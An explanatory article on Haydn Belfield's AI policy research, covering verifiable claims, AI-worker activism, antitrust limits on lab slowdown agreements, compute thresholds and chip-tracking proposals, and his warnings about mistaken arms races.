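# Haydn Belfield on compute governance and UK frontier AI policy

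## Belfield's career and his early work on restraining AI developers

Haydn Belfield is a British researcher in AI policy. He is best known for arguing that governments can regulate the most advanced AI through the chips used to train it. He has also written a good deal of advice on what Britain should do. Most of his papers have co-authors, and a few have dozens.

Belfield studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, then worked in Parliament as senior researcher to a Labour MP in the shadow cabinet. His University of Oxford profile also lists him as the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In January 2017 he joined Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival. According to his CSER profile, the centre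 tripled in size over his first five years there, and he advised the British, American and Singaporean governments. He also held a fellowship at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), where his University of Cambridge page lists him as co-chair of a project on the global politics of AI. Alongside these jobs he began an Oxford doctorate on why arms control has worked better for some weapons than for others, and what AI governance can learn from that. He has since moved to Google DeepMind, whose parent company is one of the developers he had been writing about. His research also extends beyond AI, and his chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* deals with whether humanity could recover from the collapse of its societies.

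Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, together with the chips that supply it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues identify these models by the record amounts of compute used to train them in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

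Before compute became his main subject, Belfield worked on the more general question of what might restrain AI developers when no law yet does.

### Checking what developers claim

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others including Belfield, was mostly about criminals, terrorists and hostile states. Brundage and his co-authors expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible, and they sorted the threats into digital, physical and political security. They advised developers to consider misuse before publishing, and sometimes to withhold work. This advice relied on developers to restrain themselves and gave outsiders no way to check whether they did.

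Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, took up that gap. The report has 59 authors, with Belfield among the leading ones. Its central idea is the verifiable claim: a statement definite enough to be false, for which people can produce evidence and arguments that bear on how likely it is to be true. "We take safety seriously" fails the test. "We ran these tests on this model before release, with these results" passes it. The authors proposed ten mechanisms that would let developers make such claims and let others check them:

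- **Institutions:** third-party audits; red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses; bounties for anyone who reports a bias or safety flaw; and shared reports of incidents.
- **Software:** audit trails, which log the steps in a system's design and operation; research into interpreting how models reach their outputs; and machine learning that protects the privacy of data.
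- **Hardware:** secure hardware for machine learning; precise measurement of the compute in a project; and computing support for academics, so that they can test what industry says.

Suppose a company claims that the model it sells for sorting job applications rejects qualified men and women at the same rate. Customers can't check this because they see neither the model nor the test data. A rival would have the skill to check, but the company will never give it access. An independent auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, run the model on applications whose right answers the auditor already knows, and publish the two rejection rates while keeping the model secret. An audit trail lets the auditor confirm that the tested model is the one on sale.

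Audits have obvious weaknesses. Someone has to pay the auditor, the company has a say in what the auditor sees, and a clean result covers only the claim in question. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended a task force to work out how to conduct and fund audits, so they plainly considered these questions unsettled. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a shorter version by twelve authors, appeared in *Science* in 2021 and emphasised auditing and incident sharing. Both papers propose mechanisms without testing whether they change a working developer's behaviour.

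### Pressure from the people who build the systems

A company can also refuse an audit, so something has to deter it from refusing. In his sole-authored paper *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Belfield looked for that deterrent among the people who work on AI. By "AI community" he means researchers, engineers, students and campaigners, mainly in American and European labs. He surveyed what they had achieved between 2013 and 2019.

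Some of his cases concern autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. Campaigners launched a campaign for an international ban in 2013, and by the end of that year states had agreed to discuss the issue under a UN arms convention. By the time Belfield wrote, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter published in July 2015. In April 2018, fifty researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed it was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not develop them.

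Other cases concern safety and ethics in general. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. The letter was followed by several research centres, statements of principle and the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and non-profits that discusses good practice. These successes are softer, because it is hard to point to a company that did something it would rather not have done.

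In March 2018, news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April, 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, and in October it withdrew from the bidding for a large military cloud contract. A month later, 20,000 staff and contractors walked out over sexual harassment, which helped to end forced arbitration for full-time employees. Belfield also lists campaigns that staff did not clearly win, such as their letters against corporate contracts with US immigration agencies.

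He explains the record with two bodies of theory. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who have recognised authority on a policy question and share beliefs about it; the scientists and strategists behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are a standard example. Drawing on the political scientist Mai'a Cross, Belfield says such a group persuades best under five conditions:

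1. The issue is uncertain and prominent.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers.
3. The issue involves technical systems and respected data.
4. The experts get in early, while the questions still look technical.
5. They are credible and more united than their opponents.

He thought all five broadly held for AI, though he expected the window to narrow as the subject grew familiar and more political.

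The other theory concerns bargaining between workers and employers. It treats a side's bargaining power as how much it can make the other lose if talks break down, and how well it can bear its own losses. Belfield again considers five factors, four of which favour the staff. Their employers sell to consumers and so fear bad publicity. The employers also depend on highly skilled people and can't keep operating with minimal staff. Demand for those people exceeded supply, as salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little industry experience suggested. Staff were also willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had quit a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5% of tech workers generally. The fifth factor, the structure of bargaining, counts against the staff because few belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

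He concluded that success so far had rested on a coherent shared culture and a scarcity of talent, but he left open whether either would last. It was unclear how scarce talent was, with estimates of the pool ranging from 22,400 to 300,000 people.

The bargaining theory is plausible but loose. Belfield chose his cases to illustrate it, so there is no matched set of failures to compare them with. Google had both scarce staff and nervous consumer-facing management, so it is impossible to say which produced the result. The KAIST boycott doesn't fit the theory very well either, because its signatories were threatening to stop collaborating with someone else's institution. It is also unclear how long a win lasts. In February 2025, Google removed the promise not to build AI for weapons from its AI principles. Belfield had allowed for something like this when he wrote that the people who wanted an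 accommodation with the military might prove the more cohesive side.

### The 2026 letter, and what happens when talent stops being scarce

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171.

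Belfield's account of expert communities fits the 2026 letter well. The signatories share a diagnosis, speak on a technical matter within their competence, and are trying to set the terms of debate before policy is settled. His account of bargaining hardly fits, because nobody threatens to leave and the signatories demand nothing of their employers. Several of them are the employers, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Maven letter had more than twice as many signatories, all from one company, and they were opposing their own management. The 2026 letter is therefore decent evidence for the shared-culture half of Belfield's conclusion, but almost no evidence on the scarcity half.

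It also shows a gap in the bargaining theory, which deals with one employer at a time. The signatories write that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If staff at one lab won a slowdown, a rival could take the lead.

The scarcity of specialists, which gives staff leverage over AI companies, now looks uncertain. In 2020 Belfield considered that staff might lose this leverage if universities trained more specialists than companies needed, or if companies shifted from research to routine implementation. He did not consider AI systems doing the research, which the signatories say the leading companies believe could be close.

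The following is an inference from Belfield's framework, not a claim he makes in the paper. Two of his five factors would turn against the staff if AI systems did most of a developer's research. The developer could continue with very few people, and its supply of replacement labour would depend on how many chips it had, so a walkout would harm it much less. For a while the remaining staff might matter more, since a few dozen people who direct and check the AI systems would be harder to lose than any few dozen of 3,000 engineers. But a few dozen people are also easier to pay well and to select for loyalty. They might still be respected as experts after their labour was no longer scarce, which would leave them able to warn and testify but less able to refuse. If that is right, the threat of leaving will weaken over time. Belfield considered that threat very important, and returned to it in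 a later essay on the nuclear-age figures Leo Szilárd and Daniel Ellsberg.

### Agreements between rivals, and the law against them

If no company will slow down alone, the obvious remedy is an agreement to slow down together. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who signed the 2026 letter, wrote that he would like the labs to start designing mechanisms for this before the government gets involved. But competitors who agree to hold back their products look a lot like a cartel.

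Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer, had worked through this problem for European Union law in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). EU competition law applies to foreign companies with customers in the EU, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The main rule, Article 101(1) of the EU's founding treaty, prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An informal understanding counts as an agreement, even if nobody acts on it. Some agreements, such as fixing prices, limiting output or paying a rival to delay a product, are infringements "by object", so regulators need not show that they affected the market.

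Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies can prove that it meets four conditions: it improves production or promotes technical progress, it gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, it includes only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving that benefit, and it does not eliminate real competition.

Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of cooperation. The table gives the main ones.

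| Form of cooperation | What creates the legal risk | How Hua and Belfield would restructure it |
|---|---|---|
| Assist Clause: a developer promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a like-minded rival that is close to human-level AI | Rivals agree on the promise together, or a major competitor leaves the race late on | Each company adopts the clause alone and helps in ways that do not cut overall output |
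| Windfall Clause: a developer promises to give away part of its earnings above a threshold | Companies agree with one another to sign, and so weaken their reasons to compete | Companies sign separately and limit the disincentive |
| Monitoring, red-teaming and incident sharing | Rivals learn one another's technology or plans | A third party does the checking; companies share the minimum, in aggregate where possible |
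| Advance warning of a release | The rival gains the power to delay it | The warning carries no veto |
| Common benchmarks and audit trails | Insiders shut newcomers out | An open process, with access on fair terms |
| Publication norms | A ban on release amounts to a limit on output | Voluntary guidance; redacted release, or release to a trusted circle |

Voluntary guidance, incident reports open to everyone and genuinely independent decisions carry little or no risk. They apply the same reasoning to a slowdown. A company that decides entirely on its own to slow its research is probably outside Article 101(1), but it may be in breach if it agrees the timing or method with a rival. Moving researchers to safety work is easier to defend than sending them home, because the companies can at least argue that consumers gain a better product.

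Hua and Belfield conclude that easy changes of this kind reconcile the two aims in most cases, and that competition law and AI governance both seek to prevent concentrations of power. This is convincing for audits and standards, but not yet for a slowdown. They recommend that companies act alone, but companies won't slow down alone without some assurance about their rivals, which an agreement would have provided. The exemption is of limited help because companies would have to show that the safety gain outweighs the lost competition, and Hua and Belfield admit that the benefit of keeping research from malicious actors is harder to measure than the battery life of a fire alarm. They also concede that some cases leave a real trade-off, and recommend specialist advice.

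Five years later the question reached an American court. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Two days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company did not intend to wait for a waiver. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US counterpart of Article 101(1). Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the companies' public statements and do not allege that the safety fears are fake. Whether those statements amount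 to an agreement is for the court to decide, but the plaintiffs' theory is recognisable under Hua and Belfield's reading of the European rules.

Good motives may not help the defendants much. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues cited a Supreme Court case in which engineers argued that competing on price was unsafe. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of antitrust law. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, also cited the case. Most of the experts surveyed opposed a special exemption for AI companies but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the talk of waivers suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern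 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

US authorities have been cool toward AI companies' bid for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration called the bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. If the government imposed a pace, rivals would not have to agree on one among themselves. That is a good legal reason for the employees to have addressed their letter to Washington, whether or not they had it in mind.

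Belfield and Hua also applied competition law to the companies that supply the chips. In *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), published on the legal site Verfassungsblog, they argue that regulators have neglected compute although a handful of companies dominate its supply. Only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and only TSMC can manufacture the most advanced chips. Mergers, abuse of dominance, cartels and state subsidies could all raise problems. Even a well-meant agreement to build security features into AI chips might shut out new entrants if it were badly structured. Compute would also be easier to regulate than talent or data, because chips are physical and countable, and an authority can order a company to sell or share them.

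The piece's figures for the graphics processor market, 20% for Nvidia and 62% for Intel, are misleading because they are shares of graphics chips for personal computers and badly understate Nvidia's hold on AI. Correcting them strengthens the piece's argument. Bologa (2026) reported in *AI Antitrust* that by December 2026 regulators in the US and Europe were investigating the monopolisation of key parts of the AI supply chain. This concentration is awkward for Belfield because it is bad for competition but very convenient for anyone who wants to govern AI through its chips.

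## Computing power as the point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2024 with 19 authors, makes the fullest case for governing AI through its chips. Belfield is one of its three corresponding authors, with Girish Sastry of OpenAI and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The authors warn that they do not all endorse every claim in the paper, and they disagreed about which of its policies would be desirable. It is best read as a survey of the policies that chips make possible. Belfield's own preferences are clearer in a paper he wrote alone seven months later.

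### Why chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, plus people who know what to do with them. The 2024 paper rates each of these on four properties that matter to a regulator:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
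| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and its owner needs permits, a power connection and a very large building. But observers can't tell from the building what runs inside it, and the authors concede that a determined state could put a cluster underground.

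Whoever holds chips can cut off other users, and two users can't have the same processing time. Many people can use the same algorithm at once, and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips also have published specifications, so a regulator can add up their capacity, whereas there is no good unit for measuring talent. The supply of chips is also concentrated. Nvidia designs over 90% of data-centre graphics processors, and TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies in their own markets.

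Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million. Computing performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips.

According to the paper, regulating how people use AI, as most product law does, instead of regulating computing power would come too late for the worst risks. Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, thieves can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), and a model can do harm inside the company that built it before any customer sees it.

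### Three uses of control over compute

The first use is visibility, which means knowing who is building what. Most developers rent their chips from a few cloud companies, which already bill by the chip-hour. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 H100s for 96 days. Each chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, for a total of about 10²⁶ FLOP. The cloud company can calculate this from the invoice and report it to a regulator without looking at the customer's data. A customer could split the job among several providers, so the regulator has to combine their reports. The combined file would be a valuable target for spies.

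Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what. The authors expect better algorithms and cheaper hardware to bring today's frontier abilities within reach of what they call "ungovernable" compute, meaning chips too common to regulate without doing more harm than good. A government could prepare by giving defenders of computer networks access to the largest clusters now, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equivalent models on ordinary machines.

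The third use is enforcement. A regulator can fine a developer, but some of the paper's proposals would enforce the rules through the hardware. In remote enforcement, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid digital licence. The licence expires after some weeks, and the regulator signs a new one only if the owner is complying. Without a new licence, the chip can no longer run at full speed, so the regulator needn't send anyone to the building.

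Such a power is alarming as well as useful, and the authors are frank about that. Their list of risks includes invasion of privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and the concentration of power in whoever controls the chips. It also includes three ways for the policy to fail: progress in algorithms and hardware, specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute, and the incentive for rivals to evade controls or build their own supply chain. They propose five guardrails:

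1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing.
2. Develop and use methods that preserve privacy.
3. Use controls on compute only for risks that justify acting in advance.
4. Review the list of controlled chips periodically.
5. Attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control.

The first guardrail limits the regime the most. The authors estimate that the regime would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, leaving out phones, laptops and games consoles. The fifth guardrail is much vaguer, and it is the one that would have to restrain a government that wanted to abuse the system.

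### Belfield's domestic regime

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) turned these options into a programme. He wrote the paper in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025. Its later parts propose an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement, both of which depend on rules that each country would first adopt at home.

A company planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, which Belfield treats as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny, would first have to notify the government. As models grew more dangerous, it would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already do this. Eventually the company might need the regulator's approval before training began.

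The company would also have to protect the model from theft. RAND, an American research institute, grades security for AI models from SL1 to SL5. Belfield noted that no company had reached SL3, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Keeping out a hostile state requires SL4 or SL5, and he expected companies to need help from their countries' intelligence services to achieve that.

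The next set of duties is aimed at developers that don't disclose their training runs. Companies would report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and auditors would receive anonymised usage reports. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, which may not respond in time if they are busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether a chip is in use without learning anything about the work it is doing.

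The final step is approval for release. Independent testers would examine the model during and after training, and the regulator could require more tests, safeguards or training before allowing its release. A developer that refused any of this would lose permission to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run.

Belfield argues that the burden would be light because only a few companies can attempt such runs, and each only once or twice a year. This fairly answers the charge that regulation crushes small firms. His political starting point is weaker, because the American duties he built on came from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, six months before Belfield posted the paper. He also took 10²⁶ to be a shared standard, but the EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵.

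Legislators have mostly stopped at the early stages. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared American state bills and foreign rules up to June 2026. It found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. Requiring approval before training would go far beyond current practice.

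### Building the rules into the chips

Conditional access to chips only works if governments know where the chips are. The simplest tool is a registry. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity that is hard to forge, perhaps a fingerprint based on tiny physical irregularities, and every later seller records the transfer. Auditors then visit and ask to see a random sample of the registered chips, and the last registered owner has to explain any that are missing. If a tenth of the chips are missing, the chance that a sample of 50 includes none of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent.

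Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and each sale is a chance to divert them.

Visits are expensive, so researchers have also looked for a way to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip to a chip 1,000 km away takes at least 10 ms. Belfield gives a figure of a few microseconds when describing the check, which is far too small because a signal could travel out and back over only a few hundred metres in that time.

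The check can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because a slow network may have delayed the reply. It is also imprecise. Beijing is roughly 950 km from Seoul, so a 10 ms reply to a server in Seoul doesn't rule out Beijing. Servers closer to the chip give tighter limits on its location. A thief who extracted the secret key could have another machine answer in the chip's place, and even a genuine reply doesn't show who is renting the chip over the internet.

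Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had worked with two colleagues to compare five kinds of location check. Only response timing and physical inspection met their requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. Feldgoise still says that timing has serious limitations, and he would keep inspections for following up leads.

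Other proposals restrict what a chip can do once installed. Training a frontier model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A chip that can communicate quickly with only a small group of others still works well for small jobs but poorly in a giant cluster. The US tried something similar in October 2022, when its export rules restricted chips partly by how fast they could communicate. Nvidia designed versions with slower links for China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. Engineers can evidently adapt to such a limit, at least when it is mild.

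Multiparty control goes further by dividing the authority to start a large training run. The chips might require signatures from two out of three parties, such as the developer, its home regulator and an international body. This would prevent any one party from secretly launching a dangerous run, or any one government from switching off everyone else's chips. But two parties acting together could still do either, and a flaw in the signing system would affect every data centre that relied on it.

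By December 2026, only the location checks had moved far beyond the proposal stage; the international registry, networking caps, multiparty control and remote enforcement remained proposals. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of its products for audits by the US Commerce Department. This is a supplier's condition of business and applies only to some customers. The Chip Security Act, which would make location checks a legal requirement, was still a bill in mid-November. It would accept inspections, timed signals or company attestations, which rest only on the company's word. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account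 that Nvidia staff considered the measures perfectly feasible, although Nvidia's own trade association had called them "potentially infeasible".

### Whether training compute still tracks danger

All of these mechanisms depend on the assumption that a dangerous model needs a great many chips. An appendix to the 2024 paper compares chips with uranium, and Belfield relies on the comparison too. Chips and uranium are both physical, hard to produce, and necessary for a dangerous product whose design is much harder to contain. Chips look easier to control in one respect. Belfield points out that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

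The comparison fails on quantity because the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as algorithms improve, whereas physics roughly fixes the amount of fissile material a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its yardstick.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, raised this objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Better data, better designs and more work after the main training run were letting small models overtake much larger ones, so a fixed threshold would miss many of the models it was supposed to catch. Belfield conceded a similar point two months later, writing that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved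 significantly.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. By then, the customer who needed 30,000 chips for 96 days would need only about 830 for the same period. These would draw about one megawatt instead of 38 and be much harder to find from a satellite.

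The arithmetic probably overstates how quickly small developers catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Leading companies also keep their best methods secret. Neither point solves the problem with Belfield's threshold, because frontier companies benefit fully from the improvements.

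On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. A rule set at 10²⁶, meant to catch the few most capable models in the world, would therefore have missed several of them. Belfield had thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030, up from 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Steady growth between those figures would pass 10²⁷ in 2026, at least ten times what most of these Claude models used.

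backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That is right, and Kaplan's figures cover only one company. But a threshold that catches a developer's largest model and misses others at the frontier is not doing its job.

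Defenders of thresholds reply that governments can revise them, but the two reasons for doing so require opposite changes. Belfield wanted the threshold to rise over time so that it would always cover only the few largest runs. But catching every model with a particular dangerous ability requires lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. A falling threshold would cover more and more developers, and Belfield could no longer argue that the burden is light.

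Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 tries to avoid this problem. The Decoder reports that it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The criteria could be reviewed every year, and capability tests would eventually replace them. The financial thresholds protect small firms but would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model.

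David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, nevertheless objected that a 10²⁵-FLOP threshold could burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that the threshold is about 100 times below the leading models. Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, puts most of Anthropic's models at less than ten times the threshold.

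A threshold that rises with the frontier still has some value as a warning system. The developers with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms, so they will usually reach a dangerous ability first. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches it about 15 months later. That delay gives useful time to prepare defences if somebody has tested the leader's model and told the people who need to know.

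The better reply is that compute remains vital for research even if single training runs are getting smaller. Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and developers are spending accordingly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

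Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to measure how much research compute matters. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have increased its research compute to match, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a regulator cut a company's research compute by 90% and its labour stayed the same, progress would fall to 0.1^0.45, or about 35% of its former pace. The exponents are rough, but research compute would be worth controlling with any similar values.

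In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their compute in chip-hours, label what each job was for, and limit the share that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, with 51% serving customers. A company's total stock of chips is much harder to hide than one efficient training run, so the argument for regulating compute because it is visible still holds. But the regulator would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, which requires access to the company's records. Counting chips was supposed to make that access less necessary. Dean and Larsen think a basic version of their scheme would not withstand determined cheating, and that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

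## International agreements, an allied AI project and the warning against races

National rules don't bind foreign developers, and people often argue against having any rules because a foreign rival might pull ahead. In 2022 Belfield warned that this fear can be mistaken and dangerous. In 2024 he designed international institutions to manage it, and one of these, an allied AI project, looks a lot like the racing he had warned against.

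### Two mistaken races

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two American "sprints", or crash programmes to build a dangerous technology before a rival does. Belfield relies mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner at RAND who later became a whistleblower.

The physicist Leo Szilárd conceived the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to pursue a bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941, and in its peak year it cost 0.4% of American GDP. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a similar effort. His advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Joseph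 Rotblat, a physicist on the American project, learned in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign. Belfield thinks the American programme brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade.

The other case is the "missile gap". The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957, and in November a government study, the Gaither Report, warned that the United States was falling behind. The US Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets could have several hundred missiles as early as 1959, enough to destroy most American bombers before they could retaliate. The United States rushed to build its own. But in 1958 the Soviet leadership had decided against a build-up. By Ellsberg's account, a 1961 intelligence estimate found four Soviet missiles at a single site, compared with about forty American ones. Belfield thinks the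 American rush brought the stockpiling of such missiles forward by around five years.

In both cases the Americans started before their rival had dropped out, so they could not have discovered the mistake at the outset. They could have stopped once they discovered it, but work on the bomb continued after 1944, and Belfield notes that the United States didn't slow its missile programme in 1960–62 either.

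Belfield feared a repeat with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Well-meaning experts might come to believe in an "AGI gap" and call for a sprint to close it. He thought the likeliest version was a project by the United States, perhaps with close allies, motivated by fear of a Chinese one. He drew three lessons:

1. Make sure you are actually in a race, by tracking a rival's researchers, chips and spending.
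2. Be careful when people insist on secrecy. Officials classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret, which helped to keep the missile gap alive as a myth.
3. Don't give up your power as an expert too easily, since a sprint needs scientists to argue for it and then to work on it.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised several objections to Belfield's essay. One suspected hindsight bias, arguing that sprinting was the right bet in 1939 because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible. Belfield agreed about the bet, and his essay had already called the scientists "arguably right" given what they knew. He was more interested in why they didn't stop later, when they had better information. Another reader objected that two chosen cases can't show that people usually overestimate their enemies. The essay also mentions a case of the opposite error, when American analysts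 expected the Soviets to need a decade to build their first bomb. Belfield conceded the point and said he meant only that people who feel they must sprint should stop and check, not that "all sprints are wrong". That is sensible advice, but it gives no reason to expect that people who check will find they aren't in a race.

The reader also objected to the third lesson, saying that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that he had two failures in mind: joining a campaign for a sprint because it seems inevitable, and staying on when the reason for it has gone.

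Belfield and Christian Ruhl put the argument more carefully in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022. They borrow the term "suboptimal arming" from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who uses it for a military build-up poorly matched to a state's security environment. The term separates the question of whether a state was wrong about its rival from the question of whether arming made it worse off, which the essay tends to merge. Belfield and Ruhl accept that some sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do little harm. They also cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, so a country might spend heavily to match an ability its rival doesn't have. They thought the United States and its allies led China in chips, research and talent, and had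 no need to panic.

Belfield's test for a sprint doesn't fit what has happened since. He suggested that an AGI sprint might cost 0.4% of American GDP, or about $84 billion a year. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that five technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and was expected to rise 75% in 2026. Not all of this is for AI, but a quarter of the 2025 figure would exceed Belfield's amount. Companies reached this level in pursuit of profit, without a secret government programme or an Einstein letter, so anyone watching only for a state project would have missed it.

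### An agency and a chip treaty

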